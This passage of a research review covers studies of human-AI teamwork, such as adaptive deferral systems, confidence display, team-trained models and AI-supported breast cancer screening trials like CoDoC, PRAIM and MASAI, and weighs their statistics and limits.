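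The Modiste study had 80 online participants. Thirty worked on images of animals, and 50 answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy. Some groups used one of two versions of Modiste. Other groups always had the same kind of help, had no help, or followed a policy learned from earlier participants. Each group had five people for the images and ten for the questions.

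On the image task, the version that looked up similar cases had a lower error rate than every alternative (p < 0.001). But the researchers designed the task to reward switching between kinds of help. They altered the images so that people could recognise birds unaided but needed a model's predictions for deer and cats, and other people's labels for horses and frogs.

On the questions, the only help available was an early OpenAI language model. People using either version of Modiste did better than people working alone (p < 0.01), but on average no better than people who were always shown the model's answer. Most participants generally did better with the model, so there was little to personalise. Bhatt and colleagues had found a clearer benefit in simulations based on earlier participants. For simulated people with mixed strengths, Modiste came within 5 points of the lowest possible error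 rate, compared with 12 points for always showing the model's answer.

The live comparison was too small to rule out a similar benefit. Bhatt and colleagues measured error on each person's last ten questions, so each group supplied only 100 answers. If two groups were each right about 70% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 13 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

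Telling people where a model is weak can also help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports user studies with 225 participants in three domains. Descriptions of how the model performed on different groups of cases significantly improved team performance. They helped people correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

### Changing the confidence that people see

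Vodrahalli and colleagues also changed the help that participants received, by inflating the confidence scores while leaving the recommendations unchanged. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants.

The researchers recruited 50 people in the United States for each of four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, recognising a city, detecting sarcasm and guessing someone's income level. They randomly chose whether each person saw the AI's original or inflated confidence, so differences in skill could not easily explain the results. They then repeated the first two tasks with 50 people each in the United Kingdom, using the same confidence adjustment.

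In the British groups, inflated confidence raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities, or 5.2 points overall. Simulation had predicted a gain of 1.9 points across all four tasks. The improvement was significant for the American and British participants combined (p = 0.009). If the two British arms were equal in size and individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the 5.2-point gain would be about 1 to 9 points.

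The advice was right on 90% of the paintings, while people alone were right on about 64%, so almost anything that makes people follow such advice more often will help them. The result therefore shows that displayed confidence can change decisions, but not that the team was better than the advice by itself.

### Models trained on human responses

In *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) trained a model directly on people's decisions. In one experiment, 12 computer science students judged whether the points in scatterplots formed an X or an O. The points came from a three-dimensional cloud in which the shape was visible only from certain angles, and the model chose the angle.

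People's decisions don't provide the gradient that training needs, so the researchers also trained a small network to imitate the students. They repeatedly collected answers, updated this network, and used it to find an angle that should produce more correct answers. The students never saw a prediction from the model or learned whether their answers were right.

The 12 students' average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth (p < 0.01), and nine of them got every answer right by the end. Each student was compared with their own first round, which used a random angle, so practice could explain part of the rise, although the students had already completed five practice rounds. Hilgard and colleagues note that people found the plots hard to read when training started from a model that could classify every cloud correctly by itself. No separate group of students used that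 model throughout, so the 23-point rise doesn't measure the advantage over training the AI for its own accuracy.

*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) includes a direct comparison with an accuracy-trained network. Participants had to tell butterflies from moths, or chest X-rays with pneumonia from healthy ones. For each image, a network found the most similar example from each class. Participants saw the two examples but not the network's prediction.

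One network learned only to classify images. The other also learned from thousands of human judgments about which of two images looked more like a third. Its training gave equal weight to classification and similarity. The table shows how accurate people were with examples from each network and with random examples from each class.

| Source of help | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
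| Examples from the accuracy-trained network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random examples | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Examples from the network also trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy-trained network deciding alone | 97.5% | 97.3% |

Compared with the accuracy-trained network, the retrained network raised human accuracy by 34.8 points on the insects and 15.3 points on the X-rays, and both differences were highly significant. About half of the insect gain came from no longer showing people confusing examples, since they did 17 points worse with the accuracy-trained network's examples than with random ones. Compared with random examples, the gains were 17.8 points on the insects and 13.2 points on the X-rays.

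These gains are much larger than those in deferral studies, partly because participants started out far less accurate than the network. They had no medical training and weren't shown the network's answer, which was right about 97% of the time. Even with the better examples, they never matched the network working alone. The training rewarded agreement with people's sense of similarity and never scored their final decisions, so it wasn't based on a team-utility objective.

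### Comparing team-trained and accuracy-trained models

Of these live studies, only the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues compares advice from a model trained on a team objective with advice from one trained for accuracy. Most of the improvement among its 130 participants came from cases where people were unsure, which is where the method was designed to help.

Amin and colleagues later made a similar comparison in simulation, using photographs that Mahmood and colleagues assembled. Half of the ten classes are everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and half are dog breeds, which they often confuse. The simulated people's answers and confidence came from a pilot study with 4,644 human annotations. Unlike the earlier method, the training also accounted for the trust people lose in a model when its answers differ from theirs.

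| | Live experiment, Mahmood and colleagues | Simulation, Amin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-trained model alone | 73% | 69.9% |
| People with the accuracy-trained model | 68% | 69.1% |
| Team-trained model alone | 67% | 65.0% |
| People with the team-trained model | 75% | 70.9% |

Team training improved the accuracy of final decisions by 7 points in the live experiment and 1.8 points in the simulation. If the 130 people were split evenly between the models and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the live gain would be about 4 to 10 points.

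Part of that gain comes from the poor performance of people with the accuracy-trained model. They did 5 points worse than the model alone, probably because they sometimes rejected advice they should have followed. The team-trained arrangement beat the accuracy-trained model deciding every case alone by only 2 points in the live experiment and 1 point in the simulation.

Like Mahmood and colleagues, Amin and colleagues stopped training early, once the models were about as accurate as people. A fully trained network would probably make fewer mistakes on the dog breeds, so people would have less to add.

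Early stopping also makes the highest team accuracy in the simulation harder to interpret. Amin and colleagues' pair of specialised models raised team accuracy to 75.1%, but the pair alone was right on 82.6% of photographs, so the simulated people made its answers worse. Two partly trained networks also have more capacity than one, which may explain some of the pair's advantage over the single models.

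*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) tested agents that act alongside people instead of advising them. In the experiment, 300 online workers played a game in which the person and the AI scored only if both reached the same goal in time. The performance of an agent trained with a model of human behavior differed significantly from that of an agent trained by self-play, which means practicing with copies of itself (p = 0.0166). An agent whose training also accounted for people's beliefs about its intentions did better than the one trained on behavior alone (p < 0.0001).

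This experiment tests who the agent trains with more than what it is trained to maximize. Self-play in a cooperative game already rewards the agent for the team's result, but its teammate is a copy of itself. The p-values don't show how many points the human teams gained.

None of these live experiments compares joint and staged training in a deferral system. They therefore do not directly test whether the half-point differences found with recorded labels, or the larger ones found with simulated experts, also occur when people answer the deferred cases live.

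### How often do teams beat their better member?

Amin and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, along with several individual studies, as evidence that human-AI teams routinely do worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. The teams in the matching and wildfire experiments are exceptions because they outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

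The designs of these two studies help explain why their human-AI teams beat the AI alone. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gave people information that the algorithm lacked, and Straitouri and colleagues stopped players from choosing squares that the AI rated poorly. Both studies also tested many ways of dividing control between people and the AI, and reported the best. An ordinary advice system offers people none of these advantages, so these results are a poor guide to how often people using one will beat the AI alone.

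The comparison also affects how impressive a live result looks. The study by Liu and colleagues has the largest gain over people assisted by an accuracy-trained model, but its participants still did worse than that model alone. The wildfire study's gain is only 2.31%, but it is measured against the AI alone. A team that improves on poor advice may still do worse than automation, although people may have to make the final decision for legal or ethical reasons.

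A larger comparison of joint and staged training would be affordable with online participants. Straitouri and colleagues spent £5,280 on their 1,600 players, or £3.30 each. At that rate, the 3,140 people needed to detect a one-point difference between two groups would cost about £10,000. Paying radiologists to take part would cost far more.

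## What do medical screening data and trials show?

Breast screening avoids much of that cost because its radiologists already read hundreds of thousands of mammograms (breast X-rays) as part of their work. Researchers have also run the largest tests of dividing cases between AI and clinicians in breast screening.

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading), and doubtful cases go to discussion or a third reader. The programme recalls women with suspicious findings for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers flag, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear. Because screening finds only about six cancers per 1,000 women, a one-point change in specificity affects far more women than a one-point change in sensitivity.

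### Simulated deferral in German screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulates a deferral system using German radiologists' recorded decisions. A network trained to recognise cancer gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. The AI clears examinations that score below a lower threshold, marks those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and leaves the rest to one radiologist.

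The network was trained without information about radiologists, but the researchers used separate validation data to choose the thresholds that gave the highest team sensitivity without lowering specificity. The table shows results, with 95% intervals, for 82,851 examinations from two sites that supplied no training data.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% (85.6–88.7) | 93.4% (93.2–93.6) |
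| AI alone | 84.6% (83.3–85.9) | 91.3% (91.1–91.5) |
| AI when confident, otherwise the radiologist | 89.8% (88.5–91.1) | 94.3% (94.2–94.5) |

The team found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone, although the AI alone did worse than the radiologist on both. The AI also correctly cleared 63% of examinations, which the radiologist would not have had to read. If six in 1,000 women have cancer, the team would find about 0.16 more cancers and raise about 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women.

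The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision. It included only cancers that double reading had found, so it could not count any that the AI would have caught but both radiologists had missed. Its baseline was one radiologist's first judgment, not the full process of double reading and discussion.

### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, replaced the search for thresholds with a learned router called CoDoC, which decides from the AI's confidence score alone. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, for patients with and without the disease. It then defers to the clinicians wherever that improves a weighted combination of the whole system's sensitivity and specificity.

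Suppose 160 of 10,000 women have cancer, and 1,000 of the 10,000 get a score that the AI classifies as "no cancer". Ten of those 1,000 have cancer. Clinicians would catch seven of the ten cancers but raise 50 false alarms. Deferring these 1,000 cases to clinicians adds 4.4 points to the system's sensitivity and subtracts 0.5 points from its specificity. The router should therefore defer them unless a point of specificity matters about nine times as much as a point of sensitivity.

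The main test used records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Double reading had missed some of these cancers, so sensitivity is lower than in the German simulation.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
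| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The first CoDoC setting raised sensitivity by 3.4 points over double reading (95% interval 1.3 to 5.4) but lowered specificity by one point. Dvijotham and colleagues count that specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a drop of up to five points. Per 1,000 women, this setting detects about 0.5 more cancers and raises about 10 more false alarms. The second setting is a clearer improvement because it raised specificity by 0.8 points (0.6 to 1.0), or about 8 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women, without losing sensitivity. It also cut the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

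CoDoC and a simple threshold search gave nearly identical results when there was plenty of data for tuning. CoDoC did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning, where smoothing made its estimates less dependent on a few cases.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the AI alone for three of them, but brought no gain for the two most accurate. To check whether a better router could have helped those two, they trained one on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of confidence. Even this router barely beat the AI alone, so the two products' confidence scores contained almost no useful information about when to ask a radiologist.

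In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the work as purely theoretical, because it used only historical records.

### Half a million women in Germany

Vara, the company that developed the system in the German simulation, later gave practising radiologists a version of it. The resulting study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

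In PRAIM, the AI tagged low-scoring examinations as "normal". If a radiologist judged a high-scoring examination unsuspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists made every final decision, so the study tested advice rather than deferral.

Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI software for the tagged examinations and their usual software for the rest. To correct for this, the researchers accounted for the tag and gave the most weight to examinations that a given set of readers was about equally likely to read with or without AI.

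| Per 1,000 women | At least one reader used AI | Neither reader used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower (from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). But before adjustment, the recall rate was 16% higher with AI, so the conclusion about false alarms depends heavily on the adjustment. As a check, Eisemann and colleagues tested a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval (−9.9% to 11.6%) was too wide to rule out a sizeable bias.

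More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancer was 7.8% higher, but the interval around that estimate included zero.

In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the AI tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal examinations may be quicker to read anyway. PRAIM didn't measure how much reading time the AI saved overall. It did calculate that if the AI had cleared every examination it tagged normal without a human reading, there would have been 56.7% fewer readings, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

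### The randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI, so it needed no such correction. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Transpara, a commercial AI product, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

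Radiologists made every final decision in MASAI too. They saw the risk score from the start and turned on the AI's marks after first looking at the image themselves. The table combines these results with the trial's main outcome, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

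| | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |

Screening with AI found more cancers, with about the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The trial also met its main goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, though the upper confidence limit, an 18% increase, was close to that threshold. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" because there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

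Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI-supported screening and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, but they all raise the calculated sensitivity.

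MASAI changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so it can't isolate the effect of routing. Removing a second reader is unlikely to find more cancers, which suggests that the extra detections came from the scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier prospective studies that combined AI and radiologists in other ways, where detection rose by only 4–5%. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain could be due to different software or to its greater use of AI information during reading.

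### Did the simulations predict the later results?

PRAIM is the closest thing to a real-world test of the German simulation because the same company used the same general approach, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Simulation | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One radiologist, before discussion | Two radiologists, after discussion |
| Examinations the AI cleared or tagged normal | 63% | 57% |
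| AI alerts that radiologists accepted | All, by assumption | 48% of those shown |
| Relative change in cancers found | +3% | +17.6% |
| Relative change in false alarms | −15% | −2.5% (all recalls) |

Detection improved more than in the simulation, probably in part because the AI could now help find cancers that both radiologists would have missed. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women flagged by those accepted alerts turned out to have cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct. Radiologists in MASAI also often overruled the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the AI's highest-risk group, although they had been told to recall all but obvious false positives. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also gave AI predictions too little weight.

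False alarms fell less than in the simulation, largely because radiologists kept reading examinations that the AI had tagged normal. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women with such examinations and found 20 cancers among them. If the AI had cleared these women automatically, recalls would have been 15.0% lower than without AI. This matches the simulated fall in false alarms, but the measures differ and the match may be a coincidence.

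No prospective study has tested CoDoC in the same way. In simulation, CoDoC cut readings by two-thirds, compared with 44% in MASAI, because it lets the AI decide some cases alone. MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every examination, so it could cut readings by at most half.

Thresholds chosen on old data may also stop working when the images change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past examinations. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the data had shifted. Retuning a router on local cases may help. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved one AI to a new American population, its accuracy fell, but a locally tuned CoDoC still had sensitivity 6.9 points higher than the radiologists' (95% interval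 0.4 to 13.2).

### Routing without joint training

None of the four systems used a classifier trained to optimize team utility. The systems differed in how researchers or manufacturers chose the thresholds or router.

| Study | Who made the final decision | What determined the thresholds or router |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | AI or one radiologist, simulated | Team sensitivity and specificity |
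| Dvijotham and colleagues (CoDoC) | AI or clinicians, simulated | Team sensitivity and specificity |
| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | Radiologists | Target rates of 60% tagged normal and 1.5% triggering alerts |
| Hernström and colleagues (MASAI) | Radiologists | About a tenth of examinations at each risk score |

The two simulations were forms of staged training because they used the team's results to fit how cases were divided between humans and the AI. CoDoC can also include a penalty for human effort. The two field studies only applied thresholds to an existing model's scores.

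MASAI is therefore good evidence that a risk score can be used to choose which mammograms need a second reader, provided the first reader also has the AI's help. It does not show that an AI can safely decide cases alone. Neither field study had a group in which the AI made all the decisions, so neither can show complementarity. No study here repeats the comparison of joint and staged training that Wilder and colleagues made on the CAMELYON16 slides.

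One practical reason is that regulations and manufacturers' rights often prevent hospitals from changing a diagnostic model, so Dvijotham and colleagues kept the classifier fixed. Manufacturers have more freedom to make changes, and Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM. Manufacturers could try joint training if they had enough records of radiologists' decisions.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial model. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The improvement was therefore on cancers that radiologists already catch. A team-utility objective would give more weight to the cancers they miss, although some interval cancers may not be visible on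 the earlier mammogram.

Testing whether a jointly trained model finds more cancers would take a very large trial. If an ordinary AI-supported programme finds 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, a trial would need nearly a million women in each group, about 18 times as many as in MASAI, to detect a 5% relative improvement with 80% power.
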